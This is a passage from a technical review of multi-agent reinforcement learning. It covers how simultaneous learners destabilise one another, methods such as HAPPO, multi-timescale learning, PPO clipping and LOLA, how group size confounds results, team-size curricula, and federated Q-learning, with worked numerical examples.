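Agents can undo each other's progress even when their critics are exact. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and both receive the product as their reward. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and learns the mean. Suppose the means are −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06, and each mean can move by at most 1 per update. If each agent makes its best update assuming the other stays the same, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56.

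The first agent does better by moving up, since its partner's number is usually positive, and the second does better by moving down. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but if both agents move at once, the centres become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent instead waits for the first to reach 0.75, it does better by moving up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to 0.94.

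Kuba and colleagues' method, HAPPO, builds on a general identity. The advantage of a joint action is its value minus V, the average value under the current policies. Let Q₁(a₁) be the value of the first agent's action, averaged over what all the others do, and Q₁₂(a₁, a₂) the value of the first two agents' actions, averaged over the rest. For three agents,

Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) − V = [Q₁(a₁) − V] + [Q₁₂(a₁, a₂) − Q₁(a₁)] + [Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) − Q₁₂(a₁, a₂)].

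Q₁ and Q₁₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same cancellation works for any number of agents. Each bracket is one agent's advantage, given what the agents before it chose. If every agent picks an action that keeps its own bracket at zero or above, the joint action is at least as good as the average. Each agent always has such an action, because its bracket averages to zero over its current policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) points out that the search then grows with the sum of the agents' action counts rather than the product.

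In the climbing game, this search can miss the best joint action, (a, a). Under random play, V is −3.44. If the row player goes first, action c has the highest advantage of the three actions, 1.67 − (−3.44) = 5.11. Given c, the column player gains another 3.33 by also choosing c, for a total of 8.44, which equals the reward of 5 minus V. The total advantage of (a, a) is 14.44, but its first bracket is −2.89, so a row player that looks for a positive bracket never chooses a.

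HAPPO applies the identity to policies. In each round, the agents collect one batch of data and then update in random order. Each agent uses PPO's usual objective, but with the joint advantage multiplied by

(new probability of the earlier agents' actions) ÷ (old probability of those actions).

If an earlier agent has just raised the probability of the action it took from 0.5 to 0.6, that experience gets a weight of 1.2. This lets later agents take the earlier updates into account without collecting new data.

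Kuba and colleagues proved that an idealised version of HAPPO never lowers the team's return and that, if every agent has some chance of updating first, its policies can only settle at an equilibrium. This version penalises each agent for moving away from its previous policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so each update can change the policy only slightly. HAPPO replaces the penalty with PPO's limits on updates, so the guarantees no longer strictly apply.

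HAPPO, multi-agent PPO and a HAPPO variant with a hard limit on updates all won every battle on three StarCraft maps, so these tests don't show which is better. On simulated robots whose body parts act as separate agents, HAPPO and its variant outperformed independent PPO, multi-agent PPO and MADDPG, and their lead grew with the number of agents. But the two PPO baselines used parameter sharing, while HAPPO gave each body part its own network. Parameter sharing can hurt performance even without drift. For example, if ten agents with identical observations earn a reward only when one particular half picks 0 and the other half picks 1, or the reverse, a shared network succeeds with probability at most 2 in 1,024. The growing lead on the robots is therefore weak evidence about how well HAPPO handles drift.

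HAPPO's updates must run one after another, so the time per round grows with the number of agents. The weights also become less reliable for agents updated later, because the last agent's weight multiplies the probability changes of all the others.

Another option is to let one agent learn for a long time while the others stay fixed. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) compares this with simultaneous learning in an estimation task. Three agents each receive a noisy reading of the same hidden number and multiply it by a factor they choose, called a gain. The team's estimate is the average of the three results, and the team tries to minimize the squared error. An agent's best gain is 2 minus two-thirds of the sum of the other two gains, and the team does best when every gain is 0.86.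 The table shows what happens when agents start with gains of 0 and always switch to their exact best reply.

| Round | Gains if all three update at once | Gains if they update in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 0.67, 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1.41, 0.91, 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.89, 2.89, 2.89 | 1.09, 0.97, 0.63 |
| 4 | −1.85, −1.85, −1.85 | 0.93, 0.96, 0.74 |

Each agent tries to correct the whole team's error by itself, so simultaneous corrections overshoot by more every round. With two agents, the same simultaneous updates converge, but adding a third makes them diverge. Noise plays no part, since the agents compute exact best replies.

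Nekoei and colleagues prove that, when rewards are bounded, having agents take turns learning always converges to a point where no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own policy. But in a group of ten, each agent learns for only a tenth of the training. As a compromise, their multi-timescale method has one agent learn at a fast rate while the others learn at a slow one, and the fast role passes to the next agent after a set number of training steps. If the slow rate is zero, this is the same as taking turns, and if the two rates are equal, it is independent learning.

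They tested the method on 12 cooperative tasks with two to ten agents. The scores below run from 0 for the worst algorithm on a task to 1 for the best.

| Base algorithm | Mean, independent | Mean, multi-timescale | Median, independent | Median, multi-timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.507 |
| PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.714 |

For PPO, the method closed 58 per cent of the gap between independent learning and the best centralised method on the StarCraft tasks, and 16 to 30 per cent on the other three groups of tasks. For Q-learning, strict turn-taking sometimes beat independent learning but usually did worse than the mixture.

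The gains fit the idea that drift was harmful, but they could have other causes. Each agent's learning rate now alternates between high and low, which might help even an agent that learns alone. The method also has three settings to tune instead of one, and the researchers searched over many combinations. When they gave both versions of Q-learning the same budget of 50 trials, the multi-timescale version was better on 7 of 10 tasks. In large groups, the slow learners' changes could also add up to a problem. To keep the total drift around the fast learner constant, the slow rate would have to fall roughly in proportion to 1/(N − 1).

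### Taking smaller steps

The agents in the estimation task could also all learn at once if each moved only part of the way to its best reply. If all three move a third of the way each round, their gains rise from 0 to 0.67, then 0.81, then 0.85, which is faster than taking turns. The step has to shrink as the group grows, because the updates converge only if each agent moves less than 86 per cent of the way with three agents, 29 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with 100.

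PPO's limits on updates have a similar effect. PPO usually limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to 1.2, but with several agents, the ratio for a joint action is the product of the agents' individual ratios.

| Agents | Joint ratio if every agent reaches 1.2 | Limit per agent that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.063 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.018 |
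| 27 | 137 | 1.007 |

The middle column shows the worst case, in which every agent raises the probability of its part of the same joint action as far as it can. Even so, a limit that is cautious for one agent may let a large group change its joint behaviour drastically in a single round.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, derived a bound for this situation. A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move before the data behind the update becomes unreliable. The bound states that an agent's return changes by at least

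[ G − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ).

G is the total improvement expected from all the agents' updates, estimated from the current data. ξ is the largest possible advantage. α is the sum of the changes in all the agents' policies, where each change is measured by the probability that the agent shifts from some actions to others. An agent's result therefore depends on every agent's changes. To keep α within a chosen limit δ, Sun and colleagues allow each of the N agents a change of at most δ/N.

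The formula is weaker than the guarantee of monotonic improvement they describe. The improvement term G can't exceed 2ξα, while the penalty subtracted from it is 2ξα multiplied by Nγ/(1 − γ). With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.99, that multiplier is 990. For any discount factor of 0.5 or more, the bound is never above zero, so it limits how far the return can fall but doesn't ensure that it rises. Smaller steps don't change this, because both terms shrink in proportion to α. In the corresponding bound for a single agent, the penalty shrinks with the square of the step, so a small enough step guarantees an improvement if the improvement term is positive.

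The experiments still support the practical advice to keep policy updates small. Sun and colleagues trained independent PPO on StarCraft maps with different numbers of agents. With a fixed limit on each agent's ratio, the total policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. A tight limit of 0.1 on either side of 1 gave the best returns on all four maps compared. With limits of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on maps with 10 and 27 agents. They recommend limits between 0.03 and 0.08 for such large groups, though 0.01 was too small to learn well with five or eight agents. Limiting the joint ratio directly worked better than limiting each agent separately, even with 27 agents, perhaps because giving every agent an equal share wastes some of the permitted change.

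With limits on step size set according to the number of agents, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO performed about equally well on four maps. How the critic learns may therefore matter less than step size.

Limits on updates also help a single agent in a fixed environment, so their benefit is only weak evidence that they work by reducing drift. The fact that larger groups need tighter limits is better evidence, since the product of ratios predicts it. It isn't conclusive, because larger groups also have noisier gradients, which make large steps more harmful. Tighter limits also slow training, since a policy that may move only 1/N as far per round needs about N times as many rounds to cover the same distance.

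Duan and colleagues use a related bound to choose training data instead of step sizes. The bound limits how much policy changes in one group of agents can affect everyone else's returns. A language model writes instructions for some of the agents and revises them using feedback on how much those agents' behaviour unsettles the others' rewards. Each agent then learns from a mixture of the resulting demonstrations and its own experience. The method did better than existing ones in simulations based on real city road networks, but the demonstrations also teach agents how to earn rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to lower drift alone.

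### Anticipating how the others will learn

An agent can also treat the others' learning as something to predict and influence. Jakob Foerster and colleagues did this in 2018 with learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its expected reward Vᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ), taking the other agent's parameters θⱼ as given. A LOLA agent instead improves

Vᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ + Δθⱼ), where Δθⱼ = α ∇ⱼVⱼ(θᵢ, θⱼ)

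is the step it expects the other agent to take next. Because Δθⱼ depends on θᵢ, the gradient has an extra term:

(effect of θᵢ on the other agent's step) × (effect of the other agent's step on Vᵢ).

In matching pennies, for example, let x be the matcher's lean towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let y be the mismatcher's. The matcher's expected reward is xy. With the step size used earlier, ordinary learners add 0.2y to x and subtract 0.2x from y at each update, and their strategies spiral outwards. A LOLA matcher expects the mismatcher to move to y − 0.2x, so it follows the gradient of x(y − 0.2x), which is y − 0.4x. Half of the −0.4x correction comes from the mismatcher's expected new position. The other half is the extra term, which arises because the matcher's own lean causes the mismatcher to move.

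The correction pulls the matcher back towards an even mix. If both players learn this way, each update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.89 instead of 1.04, so they spiral towards it rather than away. Because the gradients are exact, the improvement shows that drift caused the divergence in this game.

LOLA's best-known result comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners tend to end up defecting. As Willi (2026) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, LOLA agents can learn to cooperate through strategies similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so ordinary learners that reach it have already stopped drifting. LOLA helps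 here by influencing what the other agent learns, which is called opponent shaping.

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false if the other also uses LOLA. In the matching pennies example, each player predicts a step that the other does not take. Earlier researchers suspected that this inconsistency is why LOLA sometimes fails to converge, even in simple games. Willi's thesis presents COLA, which looks for pairs of update rules that correctly predict each other, and reports that it finds cooperative solutions where earlier methods fail. The thesis also presents Shaper, a simplified method that extends shaping to grid-world games with long episodes.

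*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which an agent chooses its starting parameters to maximize its reward over a chain of future updates by all agents. The gradient has three parts: the ordinary policy gradient, a term for how the starting parameters affect the agent's own later policies, and a term for how they affect the policies the other agents will learn. An earlier method, Meta-PG, left out the last term and treated the other agents' learning as outside the agent's influence.

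Suppose an agent earns the product of its own parameter and its opponent's, and the opponent loses the same amount. The opponent's parameter starts at 1, both players update once with a learning rate of 0.1, and only the reward after that update counts. The agent's best starting parameter is 4.95, which earns about 2.55. A gradient that ignores the opponent's response keeps increasing the starting parameter until it reaches 10. From there, the opponent's update moves its parameter from 1 to 0, so the agent earns nothing. In a similar game, Kim and colleagues found that Meta-PG's performance got worse during training, while their method learned to win.

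These methods become computationally demanding as groups grow. A LOLA agent has to predict a learning step for every other agent and calculate how its own parameters affect that step. Kim and colleagues' method does this for every update in the chain and requires new episodes after each update. During training, it also requires the other agents' parameters or an estimate of them.

A neural network can't easily interpret another agent's parameters, partly because very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore write each policy as a computer program. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the other agent's program and writes one in response, then revises it using the rewards from test games and any error messages. The agents take turns, so the other program stays fixed during the revisions. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) with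 first using language models this way to put an older idea from game theory into practice. The idea is that programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, for example by cooperating only with an exact copy of themselves.

Two such agents found the best joint action in the climbing game almost immediately. This isn't evidence that the method overcame drift, because a language model that has the game's rules and its partner's code doesn't need to average good and bad outcomes the way the independent learners did. When two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the average reward was unstable and fell in the later rounds, and the researchers kept the best pair of programs from the whole run. The algorithm is for two agents. In a larger group, each agent would have to read every other agent's program, so the total amount of code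 to read would grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

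## Does adding agents change the learning problem or the task?

A group of 60 agents may score lower than a group of 20 for reasons other than drift and noise. The task may be harder with more agents, so that even perfect agents would score lower. Or the scores may not be comparable, for example because the score adds up more agents' rewards, or because the researchers tuned the algorithm on a small group and gave every group the same amount of training.

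### Crowded roads and crowded landmarks

In *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic*, Parada, Candela and colleagues (2022) trained simulated self-driving cars to let an emergency vehicle through. All the vehicles learned with multi-agent PPO on a 400-metre loop of road. A vehicle's reward rose with its own speed and the emergency vehicle's speed, and fell with collision risk, crashes and lane changes.

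| Vehicles | Emergency vehicle's speed (m/s) | Other cars' speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) | Collision risk (0 to 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 0.18 | 563 |
| 40 | 18.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 0.21 | 123 |
| 60 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 0.50 | 61 |

Adding cars to the same road shrinks the gaps between them, so even perfect drivers would have to slow down or accept more risk. Under the study's safety formula and settings, two cars in the same lane that both travel at v metres per second can rule out a collision only if they are at least about 0.3v² + 0.35v metres apart. That distance is 127 metres at the cars' top speed of 20 metres per second, and 34 metres at half that speed.

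Drift and noise may also have contributed, but the experiment can't show how much. Drivers that never learn would have made a good control, since any slowdown among them must come from the task. Parada and colleagues compared their trained cars with two rule-based drivers, but only with the number of cars fixed.

The size of the fall also depends on whether the table shows rewards per agent or totals for the group. The study's learning curves add up the rewards of all agents, but its discussion of the table refers to individual rewards. If the table shows rewards per agent, each agent's reward falls ninefold between 20 and 60 vehicles, while the group's total falls only threefold, from about 11,300 to 3,700. If it shows totals, each agent's reward falls 28-fold. The per-agent reading is more plausible. A car near top speed can earn almost 2 per step from the two speeds, or about 800 over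 a 400-step episode, so 563 would be a very low total for 20 fast cars.

The researchers chose their training settings in runs with ten vehicles and then trained every group for 2,000 episodes. Settings that suit ten agents can be too aggressive for 60, as the limits on PPO's updates showed. A larger group may also need more episodes to reach its best performance.

Adding agents can also make a task easier. In a standard test called Simple Spread, agents move around a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2025), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, point out that if the number of landmarks stays the same, a large enough team can do well by moving at random. If there are eight landmarks and a randomly moving agent is on any given one 2 per cent of the time, a team of N agents covers 8 × (1 − 0.98^N) landmarks on average, which is 1.2 for 8 agents,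 2.7 for 20 and 6.9 for 100. The average rises almost sixfold between 8 and 100 agents, although no agent has learned anything. With an unlimited number of agents, random movement would be optimal and the policy gradient would be zero.

### What counts as learning faster

A speed-up compares how much training it takes to reach the same performance, and training can be counted in several ways. Suppose one warehouse robot learns to make 50 deliveries a day, and ten robots learning together in a larger warehouse each reach the same rate.

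| Needed to reach the target | One robot | Ten robots | Ten robots compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 times fewer |
| Agent samples | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 times more |
| Hours of computing | 10 | 8 | 1.25 times faster |

The simulator runs 100,000 steps an hour with one robot but only 25,000 with ten, because it has to compute ten sets of observations, actions and updates. Environment steps are the natural measure if the robots learn in a real warehouse, where a step takes the same time however many robots there are. Agent samples are a better measure if each robot's experience is costly, for example because of wear. If the robots train in a simulator, computing time may matter most.

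*Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) compares the learning time of n agents with one agent's time divided by n. If the agents don't share what they learn, n agents take as long as one. If they share it imperfectly, they are faster than one agent but less than n times as fast. With efficient sharing, they are about n times as fast, which makes up for the extra computation. They can be faster still if searching in parallel helps them find rare rewards.

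In the warehouse example, ten robots would need to take 100,000 environment steps to be ten times as fast as one. They took 200,000, so they were five times as fast. When time is measured in environment steps, comparing agent samples gives the same answer, because n agents that each take 1/n of the steps collect as many samples as one agent.

Nath and colleagues trained groups of 4 and 12 agents on sequences of tasks and had them exchange masks, which switch parts of a common network on or off. With 16 tasks, the groups were mostly more than 4 and 12 times as fast, respectively, as a single agent at reaching target scores above about 30 per cent. With only three tasks the speed-up was smaller, but the group of 12 avoided the poor solutions in which the single agent and the group of four got stuck. Each agent practised in its own copy of the environment, so the agents caused each other no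 drift or cross-agent noise. Learners that share an environment have to overcome both to match these speed-ups.

Computing time depends on the simulator and hardware as well as on learning. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), 100 million steps took about 8 hours for five-a-side football and about 12 for the full game. The full game has 2.2 times as many players but took only 1.5 times as long. In the traffic simulation, training slowed from 31 steps per second with 20 vehicles to 8 with 60. Both groups had the same training budget in environment steps, 800,000, but the group of 60 collected three times as many agent samples and took about 28 hours instead of 7.

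### Experiments that isolate drift

To measure the effect of drift, an experiment should keep the task and the number of agents the same and change only how the other agents behave while one agent learns.

| Behaviour of the other agents | Cross-agent noise | Drift | Adaptation to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always taking their most likely action | No | No | No |
| Frozen, drawing actions from their policies | Yes | No | No |
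| Replaying the policies they had at each stage of an earlier run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning as usual | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the learner scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in these four conditions, then noise lowers its score by 0.1, drift by 0.2, and the others' adaptation to the learner by another 0.1. The learner can also score higher with live partners than with replayed ones. In the matching game, a partner that adapts may move toward the learner's letter, while a replayed partner still moves to the letter it chose in the earlier run.

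The replay has to use the recorded policies, not the recorded actions, because the new learner will reach different states, where the old actions may make no sense. The result can also depend on when the researchers freeze the partners, because well-trained teammates can make a cooperative task easier than beginners would, and well-trained opponents can make a competitive task harder. Freezing partners at several stages of training shows how much this choice matters. The earlier router study had no run with partners that were frozen but still acted at random.

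Comparing the learners with the best policy for their group size removes the effect of a harder task. Suppose 20 cars score 90 when the best possible score is 95, and 60 cars score 50 when the best possible is 55. The raw score falls by 44 per cent, but both groups are 5 points short of the best, so learning has not become less effective by this measure. In a small game, researchers can compute the best joint policy by treating all the agents as one controller. Larger games have too many joint actions for this, so researchers have to use a well-designed rule as the reference, like the central dispatcher in the data-centre study. Such a rule may fall short of the best policy.

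### Drift that looks like influence

Drift can also make agents appear to influence each other when they have no contact. Transfer entropy, a common measure of influence, is how much agent A's last action helps predict agent B's next action, beyond what B's own last action reveals. To check whether a value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle A's actions in time and recalculate it many times. If very few of the shuffled series give a value as high as the real one, they conclude that A influences B. With the usual threshold, the test should wrongly flag about 5 per cent of unconnected pairs.

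Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the test to pairs of agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. The games were a social dilemma, in which agents chose whether to cooperate, and a race, in which the payoff depended on how many agents arrived together. Over 12,000 rounds of training, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs in the dilemma and 1,999 of 2,000 in the race. In a smaller check with deep Q-learning, it flagged all 200 pairs.

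Suppose that two unconnected agents each cooperate half the time in the first half of training, when they explore a lot, and 1 per cent of the time in the second half. If agent 1 cooperates in a round, that round is almost certainly from the first half, so the chance that agent 2 also cooperates is 49 per cent. If agent 1 defects, the chance is only 17 per cent. The two agents' actions are correlated because both depend on the stage of training. Shuffling one agent's actions across the whole run removes this correlation, so the real series looks unusually correlated compared with the shuffled ones.

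Giving the agents different exploration schedules did not help, because both agents' behaviour still changed over the run. Keeping the exploration rate constant cut the share of false alarms in the dilemma to 23.5 per cent, and Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute the rest to learning itself. Deleting the first 8,000 rounds, during which exploration was falling, discarded two-thirds of the data. It reduced false alarms to 3.05 per cent in the dilemma but only to 11.8 per cent in the race.

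To fix this, they recommend dividing training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffling actions only within each block. The shuffled series then drift in nearly the same way as the real one, which makes the comparison fair. This cut false alarms to 5.25 per cent in the dilemma and 5.5 per cent in the race, without discarding any data. When the researchers added artificial links of moderate strength in the dilemma, the corrected test still detected 82.5 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent for a method that adds the stage of training to the transfer entropy calculation.

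When each run of the dilemma had four learners instead of one, shuffling within blocks had a false alarm rate of 9.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for deleting the early rounds and 20.25 per cent for adding the stage of training to the calculation. Shuffling within blocks can also hide a real influence that changes as slowly as the drift. In a test with this kind of influence, it detected 43 per cent of the links, while deleting the early rounds detected 57.5 per cent.

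### The number of agents as a training dial

The number of agents changes how hard a task is, so researchers can vary it to build a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that often goes from easier to harder. Curricula that vary group size most often start with a few agents and add more. Competition between agents can also produce a curriculum that nobody planned.

In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) double the group at each new stage by copying every trained agent, then continue training the enlarged group with MADDPG. The copies start identical but learn separately. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and can't take in extra agents, so their networks use attention, which combines the information about all the other agents into one weighted average. The same network therefore works for any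 group size.

Agents that do well in a small group may adapt badly to a larger one, so the full method trains several sets of agents in parallel and selects among them. Suppose there are two sets of sheep, A and B, and two sets of wolves. The sheep can form three larger flocks, AA, AB and BB, and the wolves can form three larger packs, which makes nine possible games. The method trains all nine, measures the reward each flock and pack earns against its opponents, and keeps the best two flocks and the best two packs for the next stage.

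In this game, sheep eat grass and avoid wolves, and the group doubled three times, from three sheep and two wolves to 24 sheep and 16 wolves. At the largest size, sheep from the full method earned ten times as much as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. All the sheep faced wolves from the full method, which may have favoured sheep trained in the same population as those wolves. With six sheep and four wolves, doubling without selection did about as well as training from scratch, but its advantage over training from scratch grew with the group.

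Long and colleagues gave the methods without a curriculum the same accumulated number of episodes as those with one. Judging by the length of the stages, this is 250,000 if only one game per stage counts. Training 40 agents from scratch for that long uses 10 million agent-episodes (one agent's experience of one episode). Doubling without selection uses 4 million, because its early groups are small. The full method uses about 32 million once all the parallel games are counted. The better scores from doubling alone are therefore stronger evidence for the curriculum than the full method's larger gains, which may come partly from extra data.

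In 2023, *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 vs 11 simulated robotic football*, by Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues, showed that agents can learn competent strategies for a game with all 22 players. A 2025 study inspired by this work, *Investigating Training Efficiency of Direct Scaling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tests whether training a small team first and then enlarging it reduces the number of agent-steps (agent samples) needed. A million steps use 2 million agent-steps with two agents and 8 million with eight, so early training in a small team saves agent-steps if what the agents learn carries over to the larger team.

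Policies learned in small teams carried over best to larger teams in tasks where agents could play similar roles. Starting with a small team helped less when agents had to specialise, probably because a small team may never learn some of the roles the larger team needs, and copying its members only duplicates the roles it already has.

### Why few to many can be the wrong order

People who start training with few agents assume that small groups have an easier task. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a version of the landmark task in which eight agents have to cover eight landmarks and the team earns nothing until it covers at least four. Two or three agents almost never earn a reward to learn from, while a team of 20 sometimes covers four landmarks by chance. A curriculum that steadily increased the number of agents scored 0.

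In another of their tasks, the opposite order, from few players to many, makes sense. Each of N players picks one of N actions, and the team earns a reward only if all the choices differ. Random play succeeds half the time with two players, but only about once in 43 million attempts with 20. The fixed few-to-many curriculum eventually found the best policy for 20 players, but training was slow and unstable.

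The better order of team sizes in training depends partly on whether the task grows with the team. In a task used by Long and colleagues, agents occupied food locations, much like landmarks, and there were always as many locations as agents. Each occupied location earned 6/N per step, so a perfect team of any size earned 6 per step. A team of three could therefore practise a small but complete version of the task for 24, and the few-to-many curriculum worked well. When the task instead has eight landmarks and a threshold of four at every team size, a team of three has a harder task than a team of eight.

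Zhao and colleagues let the training process choose the team size. Their method keeps a probability distribution over sizes. In each round, it draws several sizes, plays episodes with teams of those sizes, and trains one shared policy on the results. While the average return is below a threshold, usually 80 per cent of the return expected on the target task, the method shifts the distribution towards the sizes with the largest value loss,

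value loss = ½ E[(R − V)²],

where R is the return that followed a state and V is the critic's prediction of it. A large loss suggests that the policy is still changing at that team size, so there is more to learn. Once the average return reaches the threshold, the method moves the distribution towards the target size. A limit on each shift keeps the tasks from changing too abruptly.

A comparison version instead looks for team sizes with the highest return. The table shows scores on the target task averaged over all of training, so fast learners score higher than slow ones that end up equally good. In StarCraft, the score is the share of battles won, and the agents' only feedback was whether they had won or lost at the end. The fixed schedule added agents in the first two tasks and removed them in StarCraft, where it started with 15.

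| Curriculum | Landmarks, 8 agents | Different actions, 20 agents | StarCraft, 5 against 5 | StarCraft, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 0 | 26.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest return | 27.5 | 141.5 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Learning progress | 33.4 | 143.1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

On the landmark task, the learning-progress method quickly enlarged the team and then shrank it to eight. Another method, which kept training with more than 14 agents, had the highest returns during training but scored only 24.7 with the target team of eight. In StarCraft, the fixed schedule also won many battles during training but did worse on the target task. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to harder credit assignment in large teams. Starting with many agents and moving to fewer can also fail if the team stays large for too long.

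The learning-progress method and the highest-return version did not differ significantly on the 20-player task or in five-against-five battles. Agents trained without a curriculum earned no reward on any task, so the curriculum probably helped mainly by letting agents find rewards at all. The experiments give no direct evidence that a curriculum reduces drift.

Value loss is also an imperfect measure of progress, because part of it is noise. In the earlier work-or-rest team, where every agent works with probability 0.5, the reward has a variance of N/4 even if nobody is learning. With a perfect critic, the value loss would still be half this variance, which is 0.25 for two agents and 12.5 for 100. A method that selects for a large loss could therefore favour large teams because their rewards are noisier, even when smaller teams have more to learn.

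## When do extra agents speed up learning by supplying experience?

An extra learner's experience helps the others most, and the gain is easiest to calculate, when the agents practise in separate copies of a task. When they share an environment, part of the gain only offsets the noise that the agents create.

### Learners in separate copies of a task

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If 100 agents each try it once, in separate copies of the task, and pool the results, their estimate of its average reward is as accurate as one agent's after 100 tries. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of one, so n agents need only 1/n as many samples each for the same accuracy.

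Q-learning changes its estimates gradually, so extra agents save time by allowing a higher learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, a lone agent's estimate for this action keeps fluctuating by about 0.03, and the agent needs 69 updates to halve its initial error. Ten agents that average their estimates after every update can use a rate of 0.1 with the same fluctuation, and they halve the initial error in seven updates. The rate cannot exceed 1, so beyond some group size, adding agents saves no more time.

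Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, proved a similar saving for tasks with many steps. Each of K agents trains its own table of action values in its own copy of the task. From time to time, a server averages the tables and sends the result back. This is called federated learning, because the agents share what they have learned but not their raw data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each agent needs

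S × A / (K (1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the largest error allowed in any action value. Doubling the number of agents therefore halves the samples that each one needs.

The best bound for a lone agent has (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)⁵. With γ = 0.99, a group therefore needs more than 100 agents before its guarantee is better than a single agent's. Some of this gap must come from the proof, because with K = 1 the method is ordinary Q-learning. An earlier bound from 2022, for the more realistic case below, is far weaker. By Woo and colleagues' comparison, it beats a lone agent's bound only if K is above the order of S⁶A⁴/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 1.6 trillion agents for ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9.

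The formula assumes a simulator in which each agent can sample every action in every state. If the agents instead follow their own policies, each may visit only part of the task. Woo and colleagues proved that the group can still learn as long as its members together cover the whole task. But equal averaging wastes some of this coverage. Suppose only one agent in ten ever tries a certain action in a certain state. The other nine tables still hold the old value, so averaging moves the group's estimate only a tenth of the way to the new value. Giving more weight to tables with more updates for that entry solves the problem and, in this example, lowers the number of samples in the bound tenfold.

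The saving also holds for agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted return, as Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*. The number of communication rounds in their method grows with h/ε, where h measures how much better it is to start in the best state than in the worst, and does not depend on the number of agents. With h = 10 and ε = 0.1, their formulas give about 100 rounds and about a million updates of each table entry, shared among the agents. With 10,000 agents, each would update an entry only once per round, so the proportional saving can't continue much beyond that size.

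Between rounds, each agent's table moves towards the right answer for its own copy of the environment, and averaging cannot remove the error caused by differences between the copies. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024), K agents give the full saving only if K × (E − 1) stays below about 1/(κε(1 − γ)²), where E is the number of updates between rounds and κ measures how much the copies differ. With κ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and E = 101, this allows roughly 100 agents. Above the limit, the number of samples needed no longer depends on K, so further agents save nothing, and longer gaps between rounds only use more data.

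Experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion, though their results are less exact. *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates* (2024) compares groups of two, four and eight agents with a single agent on four simulated robot tasks. The larger groups learned faster, varied less between runs and reached higher rewards. The comparison counts samples per agent, so the group of eight had eight times as much data in total as the single agent.

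### Why some learning has to happen in sequence

The proofs of proportional savings assume that the agents can already reach every part of the task. In many tasks, an agent has to learn the first steps before it can practise the later ones. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, calculated how far extra agents can replace this step-by-step learning. In each phase, all agents act at the same time, each exploring its own copy of the task for one episode of H steps, and they pool their observations only at the end of the phase. The aim is to learn the task's transition rule well enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward chosen later.

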